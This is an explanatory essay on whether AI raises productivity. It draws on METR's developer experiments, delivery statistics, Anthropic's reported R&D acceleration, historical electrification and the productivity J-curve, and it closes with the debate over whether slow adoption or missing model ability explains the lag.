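In early 2025, METR tested how much AI helped 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces that would take an hour or two. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

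This result is now a poor guide to coding tools. The developers worked on projects they already knew well, between February and June 2025, when the best public models had time horizons of an hour or two. The gap between what they believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, because the gap doesn't depend only on how good the tools were.

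METR (2026) reported on a larger experiment that began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

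By then, it had become hard to find developers who would work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

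Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. If the developer submits only the eight to an experiment, the measured saving will be 5%, even though AI would save 22% across all ten.

METR thinks its results probably understate the benefit, but calls them very weak evidence about its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favour a large effect, so a bigger speed-up would require either stronger selection than it assumed or better tools than those of late 2025. Time was also hard to measure because some developers worked on other things while an agent was running.

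In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, but answers for value were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A programmer who builds a chart in one hour instead of three has tripled their speed, but has added little value if nobody needed the chart.

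Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial studied different people, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the earlier research, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Does more code reach users?

Timing individual tasks doesn't measure what happens after the programmer finishes. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams about delivery. *Let's talk about LLMs* reports DORA's finding that teams which use AI more deliver changes faster, but also have more releases that need urgent repairs. DORA checked whether faster delivery made these failures less harmful, for example by letting teams fix them sooner, and found no evidence that it did.

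CircleCI, which sells tools for building and testing software, reported in 2026 that most teams saw little or no increase in the number of changes they completed. Attempts to add a change to a program's main version succeeded 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in over five years and below the 90% CircleCI recommends. At 70.8%, a team has to attempt 27% more changes than at 90% to add the same number. Teams also took 13% longer than a year earlier to repair a broken main version.

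Suppose a team attempts five changes a day. If its success rate falls from 90% to 70%, its failures rise from one every two days to three every two days. If each repair takes an hour, the team spends an extra 250 hours a year on repairs.

These reports cover many teams, but neither is based on a randomised experiment. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many ways, and DORA relied on teams' own judgements of productivity and code quality. A failed attempt in CircleCI's data may not have reached users, since automatic tests often catch the problem first. The evidence suggests that checking has become a bottleneck for many teams, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline AI caused.

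Models can help relieve that bottleneck by reviewing code too. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. This is useful, particularly because Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, but other checks would still need to catch the remaining two thirds.

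When the internet company Cloudflare used AI agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, it relied heavily on some agents to review the code and others to respond to their comments. The first public release couldn't run even the standard Next.js starter application, and it had security flaws. According to a report on those flaws, the team had copied tests for the main features but missed some that the original developers had added over the years, including one that checked whether a security feature failed safely. More review by the same agents might not have revealed that tests were missing.

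### How much faster is Anthropic?

The best evidence for a large gain comes from Anthropic itself. In early 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its programs. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and that the average amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

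The jump from eight to 45 in one quarter may partly reflect a change of measure. The earlier figure describes the typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise a lot. Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code regardless of quality.

Staff estimates were lower but still high. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Claude Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports as weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

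METR then tried to measure the speed of Anthropic's research more directly, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

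METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress or may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

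Readers also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, saying this material could help other AI developers. METR took no payment for the assessment, though one of its team members declined a job offer from Anthropic.

The result also surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that METR just found what everyone expected, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence.

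### Code, research and value

The figures from Anthropic differ so much because they measure different things.

| What changed | Reported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | More than 45 times as much | 2024 |
| Researchers' output, by their own estimate in March 2026 | About 4 times as much | Working without AI |
| Progress on well-specified tasks | About 1.9 times as fast | March 2024 to October 2025 |
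| Value to customers | No figure | — |

An agent that produces more code may have added useful features, or it may have written 5,000 lines where 500 would have done. AI can also write most of an organisation's code without doing most of its research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from under 1% in February. METR found that AI working without people couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

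Even a large increase in researchers' output would speed up progress by less, because research also needs computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If the growth in computing power stays the same, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

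2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that progress on methods rises with the square root of each. To find methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

3. Better methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace would therefore take a larger gain, which Cotra puts at roughly tenfold.

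Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a gain of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. But the calculation is very sensitive to its starting value for the speed of progress. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps imply that researchers work about three times as fast.

Cotra's tenfold figure would matter for Brooks's argument. Suppose writing code has become 45 times as fast. That alone would make researchers ten times as productive only if coding used to take up 92% of their time. If the tenfold figure is right, models must also be speeding up much of the work of designing and interpreting experiments. The threefold figure depends less on speeding up other work, because faster coding alone would produce it if coding used to take up 68% of researchers' time.

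Faster research doesn't translate directly into value for customers either. If the pace of progress doubles, customers get in one year the improvement that would otherwise have taken two. That could be worth a lot to the retailer if the new model brings its refund error rate below 1.4%, but it would be worth much less if the refund component still can't get the courier's records.

In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists the work among jobs that wouldn't have happened without AI, so it presumably hadn't thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's pay. Their value depends on how many customers the errors affected.

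### Why AI companies may gain more than other firms

A computer can check the results of many AI research tasks. Patel argues that AI companies mainly care whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better, and they can test that without first developing a theory of why it works. Anthropic, for example, asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

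A retailer can measure how quickly its refund form loads, but it can't test overnight whether customers will still trust the shop next year.

Anthropic's code is also recent. The company was founded in 2021, so its engineers don't have to work around decades of old decisions, as engineers at a bank with COBOL systems do. This advantage seems plausible, but METR's experiment offers little support for it. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature, yet AI saved these developers less time than it saved the returning ones. The results are too uncertain to show that older projects benefit more, but they don't suggest that new code alone produces a large gain.

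Staff at AI companies are probably more willing than most to change how they work. They also built the tools, so they can fix faults in a coding agent themselves instead of waiting for a supplier. But such willingness is no longer unusual among programmers, as METR found when its open-source developers refused to give up AI for half of their tasks.

Access to models is a clearer difference. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, before selected outside organisations got it in April. AI companies can also afford to run models on a scale few customers could. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, nearly three times what the retailer spends on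 handling refunds.

Some of these advantages will spread. Other firms get strong models within months and the price of a given ability falls quickly, so the retailer may soon be able to buy what an OpenAI researcher used in August. But it may have to reorganise its work to use it well. Faster coding won't save much time if a new refund form still has to wait two weeks for a release date.

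## Why do organisations take so long, and when is it rational to wait?

Factories had electric motors for decades before the motors made them much more productive. The economic historian Paul David studied this delay around 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly.

In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman (2025), in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, that companies at first put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and changed little else. The big gains came 30 or 40 years later, once managers had worked out how to arrange a factory around small motors.

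*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes an intermediate stage called *group drive*, in which each motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor. Firms could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

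Electricity supplied just over 50% of the power in US factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. During that decade, manufacturing's *total factor productivity* (TFP), or output relative to labour and capital together, grew by more than 5% a year, up from less than 1% a year over the previous three decades.

Some of the delay made economic sense. Old plants still worked, so replacing them often didn't pay, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. The boom also had causes other than electricity. Industrial wages rose sharply when mass immigration from Europe ended. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and firms were investing heavily in new plants.

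British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright think differences in management and education were part of the reason. They also warn against using electrification to predict how quickly a later technology will raise productivity.

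### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory or an office takes work that official statistics mostly don't count as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this can make a useful new technology look like a failure at first. Statisticians record a second factory as an investment, but when a firm's staff spend a year retraining and rewriting procedures, official figures include their wages and not the more capable organisation they have created. This kind of spending, which a new technology needs before it pays off, is called *complementary investment*.

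Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. In year 1, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign how the firm works. They return to their old jobs in year 2, and the new procedures add $300,000 a year to output.

| Year | Staff producing goods | Output that statisticians count | Output including the new procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
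| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 100 | $10.3 million | $10.3 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1, although the staff are producing as much of value as before. In year 2, it is 3% above where it started because the firm is earning a return on the $1 million of work that went unmeasured in year 1. If $300,000 is a normal return on such an investment, the firm is no more efficient than it was in year 0. Measured productivity is therefore too low in year 1 and too high in year 2, and a graph of it looks roughly like a J.

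For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in yearly productivity growth as

true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *v* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ).

Here *m* is the total value of the assets firms create for each dollar of investment that statisticians count, and *v* is counted investment as a share of output. The last two terms are the growth rates of investment and of firms' existing stock of assets.

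Suppose each counted dollar of investment comes with three uncounted ones, so that *m* is 4, and counted investment is 1% of output. If investment grows by 40% a year and the stock by 20%, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 1% × (40% − 20%), or 0.6 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 15%, they overstate it by 0.3 points. If the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms are still making uncounted investments.

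Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate the uncounted investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect its procedures and skills. The researchers calculate that counting the hidden assets connected with computers and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level in 2017. The estimate depends on investors valuing firms correctly. A bubble in technology shares, or profits from a lack of competition, would also look like hidden assets.

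### Does AI follow this curve?

The most direct test so far, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses data on US factories from before the spread of language models. The researchers worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. Factories that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.3% lower total factor productivity at first. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI. The researchers don't consider that figure typical.

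Early adopters that survived grew faster afterwards. Among younger factories, labour productivity grew about 2% faster between 2017 and 2021 at those with more AI. Older factories suffered most of the early losses, and about half of their losses came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

These results support the shape of the J-curve but suggest a different cause. McElheran and colleagues found that factories piled up unfinished goods, bought robots and cut staff, so they attribute the early losses mainly to disruption rather than to investment that statisticians missed. Disruption is a much bigger problem for a firm than having its investment undervalued in official statistics, because the retailer's customers may wait longer for refunds while it changes the refund process.

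The evidence for the whole economy is harder to interpret. US output per hour rose a respectable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. But Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has contributed little so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI. But a few industries accounted for most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of it.

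Productivity growth in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, has sped up no more in proportion than growth in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) points to a 13.7% rise in the sector's output per worker in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. But the sector's productivity has long grown unusually fast, and each figure is about 1.8 times its average since 2010.

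The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares output per hour, which has grown well since 2022, with total factor productivity (TFP), which has grown much less. In its statistical model, the probability that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth was 57% using output per hour and 21% using TFP. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, shortly before computers and the internet brought a boom that lasted about a decade. This is some reason for optimism, but we single out the mid-1990s only because we know a boom followed. Firms buying a lot of equipment can also raise output per hour without raising TFP.

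Executives' reports of productivity gains from AI are ambiguous too. Fortune (2026) describes Federal Reserve research in which executives perceived larger gains than measures such as revenue showed. The researchers suggested that the output would come later, as the J-curve predicts. But the executives may be mistaken, like the developers in METR's first trial, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

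Slow productivity growth therefore can't show whether AI is at the bottom of a J-curve or just isn't very useful yet. Knowing whether firms are making the hidden investment would help distinguish the two. If they aren't, the J-curve can't explain why measured gains are small, and firms can expect little delayed benefit.

### What holds firms back

Most firms don't seem to have made much of that investment. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published in October 2026, summarises research that combined existing studies with expert interviews. The research found that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, 46% have got beyond pilot projects, and only one in four has changed how it works to get more out of AI. Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the research. McKinsey got a similar result from a survey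 of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. About a quarter of respondents outside the most successful 6% said their organisations had redesigned workflows around AI.

The Productivity Institute found that gains shrink at each step from a task to a job, a team and a whole organisation. In the studies it reviewed, support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour, and professionals finished writing and analysis 40% faster. But most workers use AI for no more than one or two hours a week. If 90 minutes a week with AI replaces two and a half hours of work, a worker saves one hour out of 40, or 2.5%.

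An hour a week is also hard for a firm to use. It comes to 12 minutes a day, so 40 of the retailer's clerks would together save eight hours a day, or one full-time job, but every clerk would still be needed. To leave a vacancy unfilled, a manager would have to divide up the work differently. Otherwise, the clerks may just work a little less hurriedly. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates of AI's benefits assume people put all the time they save to productive use.

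Redividing the work requires somebody with the authority to do it. McKinsey reports that firms often split responsibility for AI among IT, legal, data, human resources, risk and strategy, with nobody in overall charge. Oversight then tends to fall to the technical teams. At the retailer, IT might pay for the refund component while customer service gets the savings and finance bears the losses from wrong payments. Each department could reasonably oppose a change that would benefit the firm. The retailer also needs someone who can decide that the error rate is low enough to stop human review.

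Staff may have good reasons not to help with adoption. A clerk who explains an unwritten rule about late courier records makes it easier for the firm to do without clerks. A manager who saves half of a department's budget may end up with a smaller department. McKinsey notes that workers may resist new ways of working because they fear for their jobs. Peck reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth.

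Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruitment firm, told Peck that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their senior leaders because those leaders couldn't adapt to AI. Christian's firm earns money when companies replace executives, so his account is weak evidence of how common this is. New leaders may not know the old procedures well enough to redesign them.

Buying the software takes time too. Suppose the retailer's legal, security and finance teams need six months to approve a supplier. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, time horizons triple in that period, so the retailer may approve a product built on a model that is already out of date. Firms can avoid the delay by skipping the checks. McKinsey reports that about one in three organisations has no formal process for checking an AI system's security before using it. Skipping the checks gets a component running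 sooner but makes an expensive failure more likely.

Finally, executives find it hard to justify spending more when they can't see what the first round achieved. The Productivity Institute reports that only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from AI. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, says that AI has had "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside technology. As evidence, Peck reports that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. Slok says that companies outside technology are cutting back as a result.

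Flat averages don't prove that the payoff is zero. If every retailer saves money on refunds and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers gain while margins stay the same. Large gains at a few companies might also barely change the average. But a finance director approving next year's budget will probably find those averages discouraging. This can become self-reinforcing, because a firm that won't pay to redesign its work is unlikely to see results that would justify the cost.

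### When waiting pays

A firm with none of these problems might still delay because it expects a better and cheaper system soon. Suppose the retailer is planning over three years. If it builds the refund component now, it pays $300,000 and gains only $210,000 a year, because employees must still review the model's decisions for errors. If it waits a year, better coding agents and a better model cut the building cost to $150,000. The error rate also falls to 1%, so the retailer can stop reviewing decisions and gain $390,000 a year. The table ignores interest and maintenance.

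| What the retailer does | Gains over three years | Cost of building | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds now and keeps the component | $630,000 | $300,000 | $330,000 |
| Builds now and rebuilds next year | $990,000 | $450,000 | $540,000 |
| Waits a year, then builds | $780,000 | $150,000 | $630,000 |

Waiting is the best choice even though the component would be profitable today. A retailer that builds now and rebuilds next year ends up with the same component as one that waits. Building early gains it $210,000 in the meantime but costs $300,000, so it is $90,000 worse off.

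The result depends on the models improving. If they stopped improving, a retailer that waited would still pay $300,000 next year but have only two years to benefit, for a net gain of $120,000. It should then build now, for a net gain of $330,000. Fast progress can therefore delay adoption, and some firms might start building sooner if progress ended.

The retailer can't be sure that next year's models will improve as expected. Let *q* be the probability that they do, and suppose that otherwise nothing changes. Building now, and rebuilding if the better model arrives, has an expected net gain of $330,000 + $210,000*q*, compared with $120,000 + $510,000*q* for waiting. Waiting is therefore better only if *q* is above 70%. Models have improved quickly enough for 70% to be a reasonable estimate for many tasks, but the retailer needs an improvement on its own refund requests, not just on benchmarks.

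Building now can be better than waiting if much of the first system can be reused after a model upgrade. The connections to the order and courier systems, the written rules and the evaluation set may all work with a new model. If reusing them cut the cost of rebuilding from $150,000 to $50,000, building now and rebuilding later would net $640,000, slightly more than waiting. The retailer could also build only those parts now and leave the model-specific prompts and checks until next year.

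The retailer can also learn things from early use that it couldn't learn by waiting. Clerks who overrule the component's decisions create labelled cases and reveal rules that nobody wrote down. A retailer that waits has no such record, so it may need to keep reviewers for the first year after it builds, even if the new model's error rate has fallen to 1%. It would then gain $330,000 that year instead of $390,000, which alone would cut the advantage of waiting from $90,000 to $30,000.

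Competition could remove the remaining benefit of waiting. If rivals start paying refunds within a minute and the retailer loses more than $30,000 of profit because customers leave, it would have done better to build now. But rivals can also make waiting more attractive, because the retailer can watch which products work, hire people who have already made mistakes elsewhere and buy a finished system. British factories similarly adopted electricity quickly once others had developed it.

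A firm that gains by waiting one year won't necessarily gain by waiting another. Suppose that in the third year errors fall to 0.5%, the yearly gain rises to $490,000 and building costs only $75,000. A retailer that waited until then would net $415,000, less than the $630,000 from waiting one year. Waiting through the second year would lose it $390,000 in gains, more than the $150,000 cost of building that year. A firm that can freely replace a system later should usually build once the system's first-year gain exceeds the cost of building it.

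This reasoning probably explains some of the delay, but it is unclear how much. The executives and consultants Peck quotes mention liability, security and uncertainty about what to do with AI, rather than a plan to buy a better model next year. A firm that has calculated the value of waiting would also use the time to prepare its data and procedures, while one that just keeps postponing the decision may be no more ready to build next year.

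### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

One objection is that organisations aren't slow. The share of American households with a computer rose from just over 8% in 1984 to 15% in 1989, according to *Access and Use Issues*, which draws on Census data. The share of businesses using AI in the Census survey also rose by about seven percentage points, but in eleven months. Factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, and later took about ten years to raise electricity's share of their power from 50% to 80%.

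These comparisons suggest that AI is spreading unusually fast, but they measure different things. A household in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, while an office worker today can open a chatbot on the computer already on their desk. AI can spread quickly partly because firms have spent decades buying and connecting computers. The AI figure also includes businesses that used a chatbot just once in the past two weeks, which is a much smaller commitment than a factory made by getting half of its power from electricity.

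It would be fairer to compare redesigned factories with redesigned offices. If a quarter of organisations really have reorganised work around AI less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, the change has been far faster than electrification. But a survey respondent could say their organisation had done this after changing how one team writes reports, which is closer to moving a few machines than to rebuilding the factory. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

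Firms could still complete the slower part sooner with AI than they did with electricity. A coding agent can write the software that connects a model to an old order system, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone plan a new factory. A firm can also copy working software to all its branches, while a manufacturer had to rebuild each plant. Neither advantage helps a firm decide which department should own the refund process, or get a clerk to explain how it really works.

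## Is the cause slow adoption or missing ability?

Reorganising a refund department pays only if the model can do the work afterwards. Some people think today's models mostly could, and that firms are just slow to use them. Others think the models lack abilities that most jobs require, and that firms would quickly adopt models that had them.

One way to separate the two causes is to imagine that nobody ever trains a better model. Suppose the retailer spends $600,000 on staff and its refund component now saves $60,000 of that, leaving a gap of $540,000. If years of work on the same model would raise the savings to $400,000, slow adoption accounts for $340,000 of the gap and missing ability for the other $200,000. Only the $340,000 is capability overhang in the strict sense, because existing models can't save the rest. Nobody has measured this split for the whole economy, so people argue about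 it mostly from history and analogy.

### The case for slow adoption

The best-known version comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI "normal technology", meaning that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

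In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages in the development and spread of AI, each with its own speed limit. Developers first improve a model and then turn it into a useful product. The last two stages are parts of diffusion. People have to learn to use the product, and they change their habits slowly. Organisations and laws may then have to change, which often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

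Narayanan and Kapoor expect these limits to hold even if models improve rapidly. They therefore found it strange that interest in their work surged in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. By their reasoning, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the thesis.

They also have evidence that people underuse existing models, and OpenAI argues the same. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Millions of people didn't have to change their habits, so a better product can sometimes remove a limit that seems to come from people learning slowly.

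Light use also limits the benefit. In slides on the thesis, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of working hours spent using AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a cleaner example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said a developer at a large food company could start using Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and their leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Both firms can buy the same model, so missing ability can't explain why one adopts it later. Amodei still expects AI to spread much faster than earlier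 technologies, though "not infinitely fast".

Past technologies have spread slowly for both reasons. Electric motors could power a redesigned factory long before most firms had redesigned theirs, but steam engines spread slowly largely because they weren't good enough. *Big tech transitions are slow*, a 2024 essay, describes how Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 could pump water but not turn a wheel smoothly, so the best way to power a factory with one was to pump water back upstream to drive a water wheel again. Steam engines were also too heavy for locomotives until engineers developed high-pressure steam, and they never became light enough for most farms. Farmers who still used horses in 1850 generally did so because steam engines couldn't replace them.

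Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a cause other than slow adoption or missing ability. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more documents and arguments. If the extra work cancels out, firms can use capable models heavily without creating much value for society. They add that earlier technologies have often already sped up the steps that AI is good at, so the remaining bottlenecks are elsewhere.

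### The case for missing ability

Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over 100 hours trying to build tools to rewrite transcripts, pick clips to publish and help draft essays. These short tasks with text in and text out should suit a language model well, but he rated the results five out of ten.

He was more troubled that the models didn't improve with practice. A human editor notices what the audience likes and gets better over months, whereas a user can only keep rewriting a model's instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

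Models do learn something within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs, the model's suggestions for the next ones improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. A program can save a summary of the session, but the summary may leave out what matters. Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that Patel and the model had worked out together, because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

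In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. Another laboratory will prepare its slides differently, and the biologist will have a different small task tomorrow.

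Patel calls blaming the lag on slow adoption, or "diffusion", "cope", meaning a comforting excuse for what models can't do. He argues that an AI with human abilities should be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could order more without risking a bad hire. Firms already go to the trouble of hiring people, so he infers that they would rush to use AI workers if those workers were any good.

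He also says that AI companies' revenue is about one ten-thousandth of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. That somewhat exaggerates the gap. Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue alone had grown about tenfold a year and reached $9–10 billion in 2025, which is about one five-thousandth of the $50 trillion that Patel gives for human wages. In any case, low revenue doesn't show which explanation is right, because slow adoption of a capable model would produce it too.

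Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company SSI, suggested why a model might look more capable than it is. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he found it hard to reconcile models' results on difficult tests with an economic impact that "seems to be dramatically behind". He said a model could do remarkable things, but when a user asked it to fix a bug, it could introduce a second bug, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

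Sutskever thinks part of the reason is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers train a model on tasks and reward good results. Developers want good test scores, so they may choose tasks that resemble the tests. He compares a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers by practising for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The second will probably have the better career, because that student's skill comes from something more general than practice. If models resemble the first student, some of the gap between capability and value exists because tests overstate capability. Sutskever still expects AI to spread through the economy and have a very strong effect.

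### Is on-the-job learning really the problem?

In a reply to Patel's June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that models are worse than people at learning from experience but thought the difference was one of degree. People mostly learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning does the same, but models need many more examples and are worse at judging their own work. Greenblatt also thought that in most useful tasks something else held models back, such as being confused or bad at acting as agents.

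Greenblatt expected that simple further training would solve Patel's podcasting problems, but thought nobody had yet turned such training into an easy-to-use product. An advertisement published with the Sutskever interview gives this some support. In it, Patel says the data company Labelbox helped create a tool that rewrites transcripts to read like essays, by generating "the exact data I needed". An advertisement is weak evidence, and Patel doesn't mention in it whether the tool replaced anyone. Three months later he told Amodei that he still hired people for such work, though he now rated models' choice of clips at perhaps seven out of ten.

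Amodei replied that customers of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. It reads the existing code and learns in minutes much of what would take a new engineer months. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of past decisions, which most jobs don't have.

If Patel is right about that, whether a problem comes from slow adoption or missing ability depends partly on the firm. The retailer's model has no way to get the fact that the courier records returns two days late until a clerk writes it down, but it can use the fact after that. A model that seems to lack an ability at a firm that keeps its knowledge in people's heads may have less trouble at one that keeps good records. Written records are much less useful for conveying a video editor's sense of when a conversation has become boring.

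### What does a skilled immigrant bring?

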